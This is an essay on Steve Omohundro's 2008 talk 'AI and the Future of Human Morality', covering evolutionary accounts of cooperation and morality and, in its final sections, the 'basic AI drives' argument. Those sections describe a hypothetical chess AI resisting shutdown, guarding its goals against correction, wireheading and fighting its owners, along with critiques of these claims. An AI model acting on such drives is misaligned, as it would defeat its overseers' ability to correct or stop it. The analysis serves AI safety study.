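# Steve Omohundro's 2008 talk "AI and the Future of Human Morality"

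## The talk, its occasion and its moral starting point

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the talk "AI and the Future of Human Morality" on 19 March 2008 to a meetup of the World Transhumanist Association. In the first half, he explained human morality as the product of pressures on living things to compete and to cooperate. He then argued that an intelligent system, even one with a goal as harmless as playing good chess, would behave like a sociopath unless its designers took great care.

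Transhumanists want to use technology to lengthen human life, end disease and expand people's mental and physical abilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the association, now called Humanity+. Its members already expected technology to change human beings, and Omohundro wanted them to think about what ought to survive the change. He said Americans were still fighting over abortion, stem cell research, euthanasia and organ transplants, and that new technology would raise harder versions of each dispute before anyone had settled the existing ones.

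### Omohundro in 2008 and the record of the talk

Omohundro had a doctorate in physics. His company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on AI that understands its own behaviour and can improve itself, according to *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007). He sat on the advisory board of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which studied the social consequences of AI and organised the 2007 Singularity Summit. *The Singularity Summit 2007* (Omohundro, 2007) puts attendance at about 1,000.

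His talks that autumn rest on the economic idea of a rational agent, which picks the action it expects to serve its goals best, given its beliefs. Its goals take the form of a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Omohundro held that any AI able to improve itself would move toward this pattern, whatever its original design. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued from this that almost any goal-seeking AI will have certain drives, such as self-protection, unless its designers counteract them. He posted the paper in November 2007 and presented it in Memphis on 3 March 2008, at a workshop attached to AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AI that is not specialised for one kind of task). The ten-minute version he gave there, available as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), already includes the chess robot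 and compares it to a sociopath. Sixteen days later he used the same example in his talk to the transhumanists, after a long account of human morality.

Drew Reynolds filmed the talk, edited the video and produced a transcript with the slides. On 18 February 2009, eleven months after the event, Omohundro posted a version that he had approved and that someone had revised for clarity. That text, Omohundro (2009), in *AI and the Future of Human Morality*, is the main record. It gives no city or hall. The post links to a single copy of the video, on Google Video, a service that Google has since closed, and a search for the title turns up no other copy. (The Memphis talk fared better: Omohundro listed copies of it on Vimeo and Facebook too.)

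Because the video is unavailable, it matters how closely the transcript follows what Omohundro said. One clue is a passage on cooperation in evolution that appears twice in a row, once in rougher and once in smoother wording, as if an editor had forgotten to delete the draft. Both versions make the same points in the same order, so the editing changed only the wording there. This does not show whether the editing left anything out elsewhere, and there is some reason to think it omitted something important.

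### The vote in Memphis

A show of hands at the AGI-08 conference prompted the talk, or at least its opening. Hugo de Garis, who directed a project at Xiamen University in China to build an artificial brain, spoke there and, by Omohundro's account, asked the audience whether they would still go full speed ahead with artificial general intelligence if it were found highly likely to cause human extinction. Omohundro expected no one to raise a hand, but half the people there did. He said about 130 scientists attended the conference. He took the vote as a sign that AI researchers needed a much greater awareness of morality, and went straight on to Nazism, Maoism, Stalinism and the Rwandan genocide as examples of putting ideas ahead of people.

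Searches turn up no other account of this vote, but there is good evidence that de Garis regularly held similar ones. In *The Artilect War*, his paper for the workshop, he predicted that a war later this century would kill billions. It would be fought between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines he called artilects, and "Terrans", who want to stop them. He added that he usually ended his talks on the subject by asking the audience to vote, and that the result was usually between 60/40 and 40/60, so the even split that shocked Omohundro was normal for de Garis.

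The wording differs, though. The question de Garis printed asks whether humanity should build artilects "despite the risk" that they might decide to wipe humanity out. Omohundro remembered a high likelihood of extinction, which is a good deal harsher. Either de Garis sharpened his question in Memphis or Omohundro sharpened it in the retelling, and the difference matters, since plenty of people accept a small risk of disaster who would refuse a probable one. The programme of AGI-08's *Workshop on the Sociocultural, Ethical and Futurological Implications of Artificial General Intelligence* lists a video and a transcript of de Garis's artilect talk, and those would be the natural place to check. (He also spoke in AGI-08's main sessions, but on his brain-building project.)

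A show of hands at the end of a lecture is weak evidence about AI researchers in general, even if Omohundro had the wording exactly right. De Garis thought that most of his listeners were torn, as he was, between awe at what artilects could become and horror at the war he foresaw, and a yes-or-no vote hides that. The vote does explain why Omohundro's talk about machines begins with people.

### Why the inside view comes first

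Omohundro showed his audience the spinning dancer, an optical illusion in which about half of viewers see a figure turning clockwise and the rest see her turning counterclockwise. It is very hard to switch from one to the other, and he said morality has two perspectives that are just as hard to switch between. The "inside" view is a person's own sense of right and wrong, shaped by the customs and religion of their childhood. The "outside" view is an attempt to step back from that experience and build an objective model, as philosophers and theologians have done for thousands of years and as evolutionary psychologists, economists and legal theorists do now. He compared the pair to two ways of looking at time. In physics, all of time exists at once in a four-dimensional structure with no "now", but anyone living inside it feels the present moving.

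Omohundro thought people need both views, but that the inside view should come first when they think about what future they want. The reason he gave was that we are human. The outside view helps explain how people came by their moral feelings, but he called identifying with it a "potentially dangerous mistake".

He did not explain the danger, but de Garis's paper contains an example. The Cosmists' leading argument, the "big picture", is that a human being lives about eighty years in a universe that is billions of years old and has a trillion trillion stars, so human preoccupations look pathetic. The Cosmists are using the outside view, which is a tool for explaining, as a measure of worth. Anyone who does this can vote for extinction and feel that it is the larger-minded choice. Omohundro's ordering of the two views rules out using the outside view this way.

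From the inside view, Omohundro said, transhumanism should start from humanitarianism, by which he meant treating as precious the things that most people already find precious. He named 23 of them, including human life, love, happiness, peace, animals, nature, children, art, sexuality, poetry, spirituality, family and community. He defended the list in one sentence: "These things matter because they matter to us." He added that people may not know why they care about these things, but that this does not make them matter any less.

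This works well as an answer to one kind of sceptic. Suppose a biologist shows that parental love evolved because it helped genes to spread. That gives parents no reason to stop valuing their children, because they never valued them for the sake of genes. The answer works less well when people's inside views conflict. Omohundro granted that upbringing shapes the moral sense, so people with different upbringings will sense different things. The researchers who voted yes in Memphis may also have been relying on an inside view, since de Garis described the Cosmist impulse as close to a religious one. Omohundro could answer them only by appealing to what most humans care about, which does not establish who is right.

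The list has gaps too. Freedom, justice and truth are not on it, which is odd given what he compared it to next. The founders of the United States, he said, wrote a Bill of Rights to identify what the new country was trying to protect, and a Constitution whose mechanisms, such as the separation of powers, would protect it. He saw his own generation in the same position. It had to work out what is precious, and then find ways to channel new technology in support of that. (The founders in fact worked in the other order. The Constitution took effect in 1789 and the states ratified the Bill of Rights in 1791.)

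### The constitution in its earlier form

Omohundro had already used the comparison on 4 November 2007 at the Foresight Vision Weekend, where he led a session on designing the year 2030. Participants were to assume that self-improving AI and productive nanotechnology (atomic-scale machines that can build copies of themselves) would exist by then. Omohundro told them, "We are sort of in the role of the Founding Fathers," and called the Constitution a technology for keeping any one person from gaining too much power.

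In the Foresight version, unlike the March talk, Omohundro explained who would enforce the rules. He said that about 3% of people are sociopaths, and that most of them behave tolerably because society reliably punishes bad behaviour by more than the offender hopes to gain. The same threat would restrain an AI with no moral sense, but ordinary humans would be too weak to carry it out, so other AIs would have to do it for them. He pictured a society of humans, AIs and mixtures of the two in which everyone has an interest in obeying a common constitution.

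Omohundro then listed many questions that such a constitution would have to settle. Should AIs have rights? Should there be limits on changing oneself, such as a ban on removing one's own conscience? How many offspring may anyone have when copying oneself is easy? He already believed that thoughts should be free and only actions limited, and that the size of any single entity should be capped, because one that grew large enough could take over everything else. The cap matters because deterrence works only while the punishers are jointly stronger than the offender, and once an AI has outgrown them, nobody can enforce the limit it has broken.

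Omohundro also wanted humans to have special rights because stronger entities would otherwise overwhelm them economically. Those rights require a definition of who counts as human, including whether someone half human and half AI would qualify. This is why the March talk goes directly from the Bill of Rights to the question "What is a human?"

In March he answered with findings that make the question harder. The body replaces 98% of its atoms every year, so a person is a pattern rather than a particular set of atoms. Human genes have changed quickly in the last few thousand years. Memory is largely reconstruction, and recalling an event changes how a person remembers it later. People often invent reasons for decisions they have already made unconsciously, and patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated confidently explain actions whose cause the speaking hemisphere never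 saw. He also said, citing the geneticist Craig Venter, that 90% of the cells in a human body are microbes. That figure was common at the time but is wrong. In 2016 Ron Sender, Shai Fuchs and Ron Milo estimated that a typical adult man has about 38 trillion bacteria and 30 trillion human cells, a ratio close to one to one. Omohundro's remark that people of 5,000 years ago were genetically closer to Neanderthals than to people today is also wrong, because the Neanderthal line had split off hundreds of thousands of years earlier. Neither mistake damages his argument, which depends only on "human" having no sharp boundary for a law to follow.

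### One response from 2008

The talk seems to have drawn little attention. Searches turn up only one contemporary response, a blog post by the investor Peter McCluskey six days later. In *Steve Omohundro on AI Risks*, McCluskey (2008) referred to a recent paper and a recent talk on AI ethics without naming either. He could have meant the Memphis talk, but this one is more likely because he mentioned Carl Shulman's objection to Omohundro's design for an AI that shuts itself off after a set time. That objection is in the transcript of 19 March, whereas in the Memphis transcript Shulman is credited with a different idea.

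McCluskey liked the talk. He thought Omohundro was better organised than Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been giving similar warnings about self-improving AI, and more likely to convince mainstream researchers. One reason was that Omohundro's arguments hardly depend on how fast AI improves, while Yudkowsky made claims about speed that McCluskey found suspicious.

McCluskey took a sentence or two in the paper's conclusion to suggest that Omohundro was counting on several AIs to stop any single one from imposing its goals on the world, and he saw no good reason to think this reliable. The Foresight talk supports his reading, since Omohundro had proposed there that AIs police other AIs. McCluskey did not think the opposite was certain either, and he called Yudkowsky's confidence that the first self-improving AI would be able to take over the world "disturbing".

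McCluskey also reported that Omohundro said he had largely stopped working to create intelligent software, because he was worried about how to specify an AI's goals safely, and that Shulman's objection had helped to change his mind. McCluskey considered this possibly the most important news. If he was right about what Omohundro said, it was a sharp change, because five months earlier Omohundro had told a Stanford audience that people should not be writing software at all, least of all where safety depends on it, and that machines should generate it instead. The approved transcript does not include the announcement. In it, Omohundro says that Shulman's point "shook me up" and then moves on to a possible repair. He may have made the remark in answer to a question that the transcript omits, or he may have cut it before publication. McCluskey's post is the only evidence for it, though he wrote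 within a week of the talk and had no obvious reason to invent it.

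## Moral progress and the evolution of cooperation

Omohundro believed that human morality was improving, and he began his case with the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's research on children's moral reasoning. Kohlberg told children a story about a man whose sick wife needs a medicine. The pharmacist who developed it wants $10,000 and will not bargain. The man has only $1,000, so he breaks into the pharmacy at night and steals the medicine. Kohlberg studied the reasons children gave for their judgment of the theft, rather than the judgment itself. A young child might call it wrong because thieves go to jail and jail is painful. Someone at a later stage might say that good citizens obey the law even if the wife dies, and someone at a still later stage might say that saving her life outweighs any law. Kohlberg found six stages and some evidence for a seventh, in which people identify with something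 much larger than themselves, perhaps with every sentient being.

Omohundro saw Kohlberg's stages as a steady widening of the self and remarked that they seem to apply to cultures as well. His argument depends on this second claim, because the way children develop does not show that societies develop the same way. The evidence for the later stages is also weak. In a 1985 review of 45 studies from 27 countries, John Snarey found the early stages almost everywhere, but the later ones were rare, and he found no sign of them in traditional village societies. Kohlberg stopped scoring the sixth stage because so few people reached it.

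Omohundro's historical evidence is stronger. Two hundred years ago most societies accepted slavery, and now almost all condemn it, at least officially. He saw the same trend in attitudes to torture (though he granted that it had become controversial again), in the Geneva Conventions, in women's rights and racial equality, and in the fast-growing animal rights movement. He also cited Paul Hawken's book *Blessed Unrest*, which describes hundreds of thousands of environmental and social organisations that formed independently. These changes are real, but most are changes in what people condemn, and behaviour can lag far behind. For example, people kill far more animals for food each year than when the animal rights movement began.

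### Cameras and hate speech in Myanmar

Omohundro gave the internet part of the credit for moral progress. In September 2007, the security forces of Myanmar's military government attacked Buddhist monks who were leading protests. Someone filmed the violence on a phone, the images spread around the world within days, and foreign pressure on the government followed. He took this as a sign that being watched was making powerful people more accountable. The pressure achieved less than he implied, since the generals cut the country's internet connection during the crackdown and stayed in power until 2011.

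Myanmar's later history is much worse for his argument. In 2017 the army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. By then, Facebook was the whole internet for most users in Myanmar. A UN fact-finding mission's 2018 report, quoted by Euronews (2018), called it "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and judged the company's response slow and ineffective. Facebook did not create the hatred. *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (Opinio Juris, 2018) notes that the mission traced it through decades of discrimination that the authorities had encouraged or ignored.

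It took several more years to establish who had written much of the material. In *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar examined posts from July to December 2017 on 43 Facebook pages and concluded that the military had secretly run a coordinated network to spread fear and hatred of the Rohingya. More recently, Human Rights Myanmar monitored more than 600 hateful posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok. Half of those on Facebook disappeared during the monitoring, but most of the others stayed up even after the group reported them and appealed.

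The film of the monks embarrassed the government because it showed who was doing the beating, whereas readers of the Facebook pages could not tell who was writing them. Omohundro was right that a cheap camera can expose a government, but cheap publishing also lets a government pose as its own citizens. The investigators eventually exposed the network, which is accountability of a kind, but more than six years after the expulsions.

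### The Stanford prison experiment

Omohundro did not think progress was secure. He said that humans are more altruistic than any other species but have also committed more genocide and caused more extinctions. His main example of the danger was the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned 24 young men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. According to the University of Melbourne's *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*, the guards were psychologically torturing the prisoners by the second day. Zimbardo had planned to run the experiment for two weeks but stopped it on the sixth day, after his girlfriend told him the prisoners were being abused. Omohundro concluded that normal, well-adjusted people can quickly turn evil in the wrong circumstances, and that "we need to be very careful about the kind of structures we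 create."

The Stanford prison experiment is much weaker evidence than Omohundro supposed. For *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), Thibault Le Texier went through the archives and interviewed 15 of the participants. He found that the guards had received precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners, that nobody had told the guards they were subjects too, and that participants almost never forgot that the prison was a pretence. Omohundro said that Zimbardo had played the warden, but the warden was a student, David Jaffe. In-Mind's *Doing ill for 'the greater good'* describes an 18-minute tape of a meeting in which Jaffe pressed a reluctant guard to be tougher. *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment*, in Scientific American, concluded from the tapes that giving people the role of guard had not been enough to make them cruel.

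Omohundro's advice about structures still holds, but if Zimbardo's team had to persuade the guards that harshness served a worthwhile study, then a leader with a cause is a greater danger than a uniform or a role. That danger is closer to Omohundro's opening examples of regimes that put ideas ahead of people.

### Scarcity, joint gains and cheating

To explain where morality came from, Omohundro turned to the outside view, which he had ranked second to people's own moral sense. He began with the physical limits on space, time, matter and usable energy. Whatever a creature uses for one purpose is unavailable for another, so creatures with different aims compete. (He called these resources conserved quantities. Usable energy is not conserved, but because every use leaves less of it, this only increases competition.) Creatures can also often get more from the same resources by working together.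 Most relationships therefore involve both competition and cooperation, which he described with the business term "co-opetition". For example, a manufacturer and its supplier both want to make more and better products, but each wants most of the profit. Similarly, insects eat plants but also pollinate them.

People may not cooperate even when they would all gain from it, because someone who cheats may gain more. Omohundro named the prisoner's dilemma as the obstacle but gave no figures. Suppose two members of a tribe can each spend the afternoon making a spear for the other. The maker loses 1 unit by doing the work, and the recipient gains 2.

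| | B makes a spear | B hides |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes a spear** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **A hides** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B works, A gets 2 by hiding and 1 by working. If B hides, A gets 0 by hiding and −1 by working. Hiding is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both hide and get 0, though each would have gotten 1 if both had worked. In a large group that shares its spears, a person who hides is a free rider. The same problem arises in evolution, because free riders multiply if the payoffs are offspring.

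### How helping can pay

Omohundro went through the solutions biologists have proposed in roughly historical order, beginning with group selection. A tribe whose members cooperate and make great spears should beat a tribe that is always quarrelling, and V. C. Wynne-Edwards used this reasoning in 1962 to explain a good deal of animal behaviour. George Williams and later Richard Dawkins pointed out that Wynne-Edwards had overlooked the free riders inside the winning tribe. Omohundro added that group selection, in the more complex versions developed since, is "a very important force in evolution".

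The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak published a condition for one such version in 2006. It assumes that nobody moves between groups and that groups which grow too large split and displace others. If the benefit is twice what the cooperator gives up, as in the spear example, cooperation can spread when there are more groups than there are members in the largest group, so it could spread among many small tribes but not among a few big ones. Biologists agree much less about the importance of this than Omohundro suggested. When Nowak and two colleagues argued in 2010 that kin selection was unnecessary for explaining insect societies, 137 biologists signed a rebuttal. Many theorists think kin selection and group selection are mathematically equivalent.

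Kin selection can favor helping relatives because they share genes. According to Omohundro, someone asked the biologist J. B. S. Haldane whether he would give his life to save another person from a river, and he replied that he would do it for three brothers or nine cousins. William Hamilton turned the idea into a rule in 1964. A gene for helping spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relatives, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that a relative carries the same gene by descent. Full brothers have an *r* of 1/2 and first cousins 1/8. Counting a life as 1, three brothers give 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and nine cousins give 9 × 1/8 = 1.125, both more than the cost of 1. The remark is usually quoted with two brothers or eight cousins, for which the benefit only equals the cost, so Omohundro's version is more exact. Most rescuers survive, which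 lowers the expected cost. If the risk of drowning is one in ten, the cost is 0.1, less than the 0.125 for saving a single cousin.

Kin selection helps explain the extreme cooperation of ants and bees, but it cannot explain kindness to strangers. Robert Trivers proposed that animals also help those who will help them back, and Robert Axelrod explored this reciprocal altruism in tournaments between computer programs. In the spear example, suppose that A works on the first day and after that copies what B did the day before. B can get 1 a day for as long as they keep meeting by always working, or 2 once and then nothing by always hiding. When the chance of another meeting is *w*, always working brings B an average total of 1/(1 − *w*), which is more than 2 only if *w* is above one half. Omohundro called the idea mathematically brilliant but said that biologists had found just two examples,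 vampire bats that share blood and ravens that share information about food. Reciprocity requires animals to remember who helped them, and he doubted that it explained most cooperation.

In 1987 Richard Alexander extended reciprocity to "indirect reciprocity", in which the reward comes from someone other than the person helped. Mother Teresa's work, for example, earned her a reputation that made others want to help her. People deciding whether to help now rely on the other person's reputation instead of their own memory of that person. In Nowak's version, with the same costs and benefits, helping is worthwhile if the chance of knowing another person's reputation is above one half. Omohundro thought that ethics might begin here, and of all his mechanisms this one is closest to ordinary moral life, with its praise, blame and gossip. It also explains why he had such high hopes for phone cameras,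 and why a government that could hide its responsibility for its actions could defeat those hopes.

### Costly signals and the leaping gazelle

Omohundro's favorite mechanism was the handicap principle, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 and later developed in a book with his wife, Avishag. The principle holds that a signal is believable because it burdens the sender. For example, a peacock that survives with an enormous tail must be strong. Omohundro found the same logic in Thorstein Veblen's rich city-dwellers, who lit cigars with hundred-dollar bills to prove their wealth to strangers, and in Michael Spence's work on why employers want graduates even when the degree has nothing to do with the job.

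His most striking example is the gazelle that leaps four feet into the air when a cheetah appears. Predator and prey can cooperate here because neither gains from a chase that the gazelle is going to win. By leaping, which wastes energy and time, the gazelle shows that it could escape, and the cheetah goes after one that runs instead. Omohundro presented this as settled fact. Why Evolution Is True's *Antelope pronking* (2013) lists about nine rival explanations, favours the simpler one that the gazelle is letting the predator know it has been seen, and calls the data scanty. The best evidence that leaping signals fitness comes from African wild dogs, which were less likely to kill gazelles that leapt for more of the chase. Cheetahs are a poor example because gazelles leap far more readily at wild dogs, which run their prey down, than at cheetahs, which stalk it. The biologist Tim Caro also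 found that gazelles lost very little time by leaping and mostly did it when they were fairly safe.

Omohundro connected this to morality by treating altruism as a costly signal. A firefighter who runs into a burning building comes out a hero, and "heroes are sexy", he said. Among Arabian babblers, the birds the Zahavis studied, a dominant male will push another male aside so that he can do the helping himself. In potlatch cultures, whoever gives away the most food has the highest status. Omohundro also said that almost any animal behaviour that looks inefficient is a signal. This claim is too broad, since an inefficient behaviour may be a mistake, a leftover or a compromise between two needs.

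He also said that biologists had first dismissed Zahavi's principle and that mathematical models had then proved it. He was thinking of Alan Grafen's models, published in 1990, and in 2008 most textbooks would have agreed with him. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argued that Grafen had proved something different from Zahavi's principle. In Grafen's main model, the same increase in display harms weak males more than strong males, so each male does best by displaying in proportion to his quality. The signal is honest because a weak male would lose by exaggerating, and this doesn't require honest males to waste anything.

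Spence's example of graduates shows that a signal's reliability depends on what it would cost to fake, rather than on what it costs honest senders. Suppose a degree raises a person's lifetime pay by 10 units, and getting one costs an able student 6 and a weak student 12. Only the able students enrol, so employers can trust the degree as a sign of ability. They could still trust it if it cost able students nothing, because weak students would still lose by enrolling. If it cost everyone 6, everyone would enrol, and employers could not use the degree to tell able students from weak ones.

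In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) called for biologists to drop the handicap principle, partly because studies of its best-known examples, including the peacock's tail, had failed to support it. Two of the three also wrote the earlier critique, so the two papers are not independent, and some biologists have instead redefined the principle to match Grafen's model. On that definition, Omohundro was right that it had been proved, but his general rule that a signal has to be costly to be believable was still wrong. The firefighter example doesn't depend on this rule, because if brave and capable people can rescue strangers at less risk than others, rescues will reveal who they are.

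### Haidt's five moral emotions

After explaining why altruism might be advantageous, Omohundro asked what in human nature produces the moral sense, and answered with the work of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. He reported that Haidt had found five "moral emotions" in every culture: concern about harm, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority, and purity. Liberals rely mainly on the first two, while conservatives give weight to all five. To illustrate purity, Haidt asked people whether it is acceptable for a brother and sister to have sex if they use contraception. Most said no but could not explain why.

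That finding fits poorly with Omohundro's use of Kohlberg. Kohlberg ranked people by the reasons they gave, whereas Haidt thinks people usually judge first and find reasons afterwards. If Haidt is right, a higher stage may show only that someone has become better at arguing.

Haidt later added liberty to his list of five moral foundations. In 2023 he and his colleagues also split fairness into equality and proportionality, because some people used "fairness" to mean equal shares and others used it to mean rewards that match effort. Researchers who gave his original questionnaire to people in 27 countries found that the answers did not fit the five groups well. The broad observation that people moralise about much more than harm and fairness has held up better than the exact list.

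### A drive toward cooperation?

Omohundro's largest claim is that there is "a drive in the universe toward cooperation". He took his evidence from John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who described eight major transitions in the history of life. By his account, separate entities joined together at each one and could then do something better. Molecules came together inside compartments, and single cells formed many-celled bodies. Slime moulds are still halfway, living as separate cells while food lasts and crawling off together as a slug when it runs out. (Not all eight fit his description. One is the change from RNA doing everything to DNA and proteins dividing the work.)

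At each transition the parts could still gain by cheating. Omohundro's example is cancer, in which a cell free-rides by reproducing more than is good for the body. A body's cells have a better reason to cooperate than almost anything else alive, because they descend from one fertilised egg and share nearly all their genes. Yet bodies still need elaborate defences against cells that mutate and stop cooperating, and those defences sometimes fail. Omohundro rightly concluded that every larger whole has needed some way of keeping its parts in check.

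This lesson undercuts the idea of a drive. Joint gains were available in the spear example too, yet both players hid. Cooperation spreads where something makes cheating unprofitable, and in many lineages nothing ever has. Bacteria have flourished for more than three billion years, mostly as single cells. Omohundro contrasted his view with that of the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who saw no direction in evolution, and said that more recent theorists had moved on. But Maynard Smith and Szathmáry wrote in 1995 that there is no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time, and no evidence that they generally do. A few did, with enormous consequences, but that does not establish a force that will keep operating.

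Even a real drive toward cooperation would not be a drive toward morality. Omohundro's cooperative tribe makes its spears for war, and the soldiers who ran the Facebook pages cooperated very well. The cells of a body also cooperate, though none of them has rights. His mechanisms favour relatives, partners who can repay, and people with an audience, while the moral progress he admired consists largely of caring about those who are none of these, such as farm animals, which cannot return a favour. Abolition took a couple of centuries, too little time for genetic evolution to explain it, so its causes must be mostly argument, politics, wealth and law, all of which people can reverse.

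In *Beyond AI*, J. Storrs Hall was more optimistic than Omohundro. He argued that people have become better because they have become smarter, and that AIs will therefore grow wiser and more moral than their makers. The biology in Omohundro's talk does not support this argument. In every mechanism he describes, helping is advantageous because of the helper's situation, and a very intelligent being might have no relatives, need no partners and have nobody able to watch it.

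## Why a chess robot would resist being switched off

The robot in the second half of the talk has one goal, to play good chess. Omohundro said that if engineers built it as they build most systems, it would fight any attempt to turn it off, break into other machines, steal resources and copy itself regardless of the harm, even though people might picture a gentle scholar. His argument applies to any system that chooses actions by whether they further its goals, whether it runs on neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. If such a robot considered taking up basketball, it would decide against it because that would leave less time for chess books.

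### Expected utility and a drive around the Bay

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the theory behind this in the 1940s, and Leonard Savage and others extended it. A rational agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over every possible outcome *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability the agent assigns to the outcome if it takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is the outcome's utility. Suppose the robot values each game at 1. It can enter a tournament of 10 games, or apply to one of 40 games that has a 30% chance of accepting it. The first choice is worth 10 and the second 0.3 × 40 = 12, so it applies to the larger tournament. New evidence changes P, according to Bayes' theorem, but not U. Omohundro called this separation of beliefs from desires "absolutely fundamental".

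He argued that an agent which departs from the theory can lose resources for nothing. Suppose someone prefers Palo Alto to San Francisco, San Francisco to Berkeley, and Berkeley to Palo Alto. Starting in Berkeley, this person will pay $10 to go to San Francisco, $10 more to go to Palo Alto, and another $10 to return to Berkeley, $30 poorer. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to assign Palo Alto a higher number than San Francisco, San Francisco a higher number than Berkeley, and Berkeley a higher number than Palo Alto.

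Omohundro watched a bird attack its own reflection in his car's bumper in the mornings for months. Its ancestors had never encountered bumpers, so evolution had no chance to remove the weakness. In Memphis, Omohundro added that a self-improving machine would look for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet, and so would come closer to perfect rationality than anything shaped by evolution or markets.

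The Bay Area example shows that circular preferences are wasteful, but Omohundro needed a broader claim. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* defends that claim, but Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, set out the argument carefully and concluded that it fails. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued against it using incomplete preferences. Imagine a robot with no preference between a career in chess and a career in Go, even if someone adds one more game to the chess career. It could be exploited if it swapped the longer chess career for Go and then Go for the shorter chess career. But it can avoid this, without having a utility function, by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down.

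Thornley wants to use this gap to build agents that have no preference between shutting down sooner and later. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent with a settled goal has reason to weaken people's power to override it, but grants that the argument does not apply to agents with incomplete preferences of the kind Thornley proposes.

The theorem also doesn't specify what an agent values. A person who drives around the Bay all day may like driving, in which case the $30 wasn't wasted. To predict that a machine will resist being switched off, Omohundro had to assume it has a goal, such as playing chess, that it can achieve more fully by staying on.

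### What follows from wanting to play chess

Self-improvement comes first because its effects last. Suppose the robot expects to play 100,000 more games and win half of them. Rewriting its search algorithm would take the time of 100 games but raise its win rate to 51%, so it would win 50,949 games instead of 50,000. The rewrite is worthwhile only if the robot has more than 5,100 games ahead of it, so a machine with a short future has a weaker drive to improve itself. A bad change would last just as long, so the robot has a reason to study its own design before changing it. Omohundro doubted that locking the source code would do much to prevent self-improvement, because the robot could build an assistant with better algorithms or run new software on top of the old.

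The robot would regard most changes to its goal as botched, because it judges them by the goal it has now. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagined someone trying to make the robot play checkers too. If it then played half as much chess, that would be a loss of 50,000 games by its present utility function, however content the altered robot might be. So the robot has reason to keep spare copies of its utility function and protect them with error-correcting codes. In the talk, he warned that one stray cosmic ray might turn a book lover into a book burner.

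Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found where it fails. The ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of self-modification and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that judged the future by whatever goal it would have by then could score higher by switching to an easier goal. "Harmless" here means only that the agent will keep the goal its designers gave it, even if that goal is bad.

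Omohundro knew of three exceptions, all of which arise because a machine has to store its utility function somewhere. One is a machine that gains utility only for the time during which its stored function reads "utility = 0". It does best by overwriting its function with that, and afterwards it has no reason to change back. He thought nobody would design such a thing. Another is a machine whose utility function takes up a great deal of memory. It might delete a part it expects never to need, such as what to do if Martians invade, and regret this when they land. (The third exception is a change of goals that makes a commitment to another agent.)

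In 2013 Omohundro described a more practical case. A system that faces destruction may accept new goals if they preserve some of the old ones. For a chess robot, playing 50,000 games of chess mixed with checkers is better than being switched off and playing none, so an owner who can credibly threaten to switch it off can get it to accept a different goal.

### Counterfeit wins

Wireheading takes its name from rats with electrodes in their pleasure centres, which stimulated themselves and ignored food and sex. The chess robot might have an internal counter of the games it has won. If its goal were to make that number as large as possible, it could add to the counter directly, which is much easier than playing. Omohundro's answer was to give the robot the goal of winning actual games. It would then treat the counter as a record and protect it from tampering, as a government protects its currency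 from counterfeiters.

His example of the danger was Eurisko, an early AI program that could alter its own rules. It favoured rules that had led to other useful rules. Eventually a rule appeared that only added its own name to the list of those that had done so.

This answer describes the right utility function but doesn't explain how to install it. Designers judge a machine's success by measurements, and a machine that learns from those measurements may come to value the measurements themselves. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2013) reviewed the proposed solutions and concluded that wireheading was still unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain level of ability.

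### The off switch and other people's computers

A robot that is switched off plays no chess, so if it does nothing while its owner reaches for the plug, it can expect no more games. If resisting has no downside and even a 1% chance of success, the robot can expect to play 1,000 of the 100,000 games it would play if left on. In 2013 Omohundro extended this reasoning to killing the owner, since the chess function includes no penalty for murder.

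The robot's choice also depends on what it could get by behaving well. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, pointed out that an AI has less reason to start a conflict if it is unsure of winning. If the robot could play 100,000 games after winning a fight and none after losing, but its owners would let it play 60,000 for behaving well, it should fight only if its chance of winning is above 60%.

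It is disputed how many other goals would also lead a machine to resist being switched off. Clark quotes the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's conclusion that we should not give better than even odds that an agent with randomly chosen desires will act to promote its own survival. Clark replies that stopping early hinders an agent in pursuing any goal that takes time to achieve. This reply supports the argument about the chess robot, but not the claim that almost any goal would have the same effect. *AI prediction case study 5* raises the related objection that human beings are intelligent and have goals but mostly do not behave like this. Omohundro would probably have answered that people are not fully rational and care about many things at once, but that answer limits his conclusion to machines that are unlike us in both respects. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) makes the suitably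 careful claim that a system may have a reason to stay active if this helps it complete its goal.

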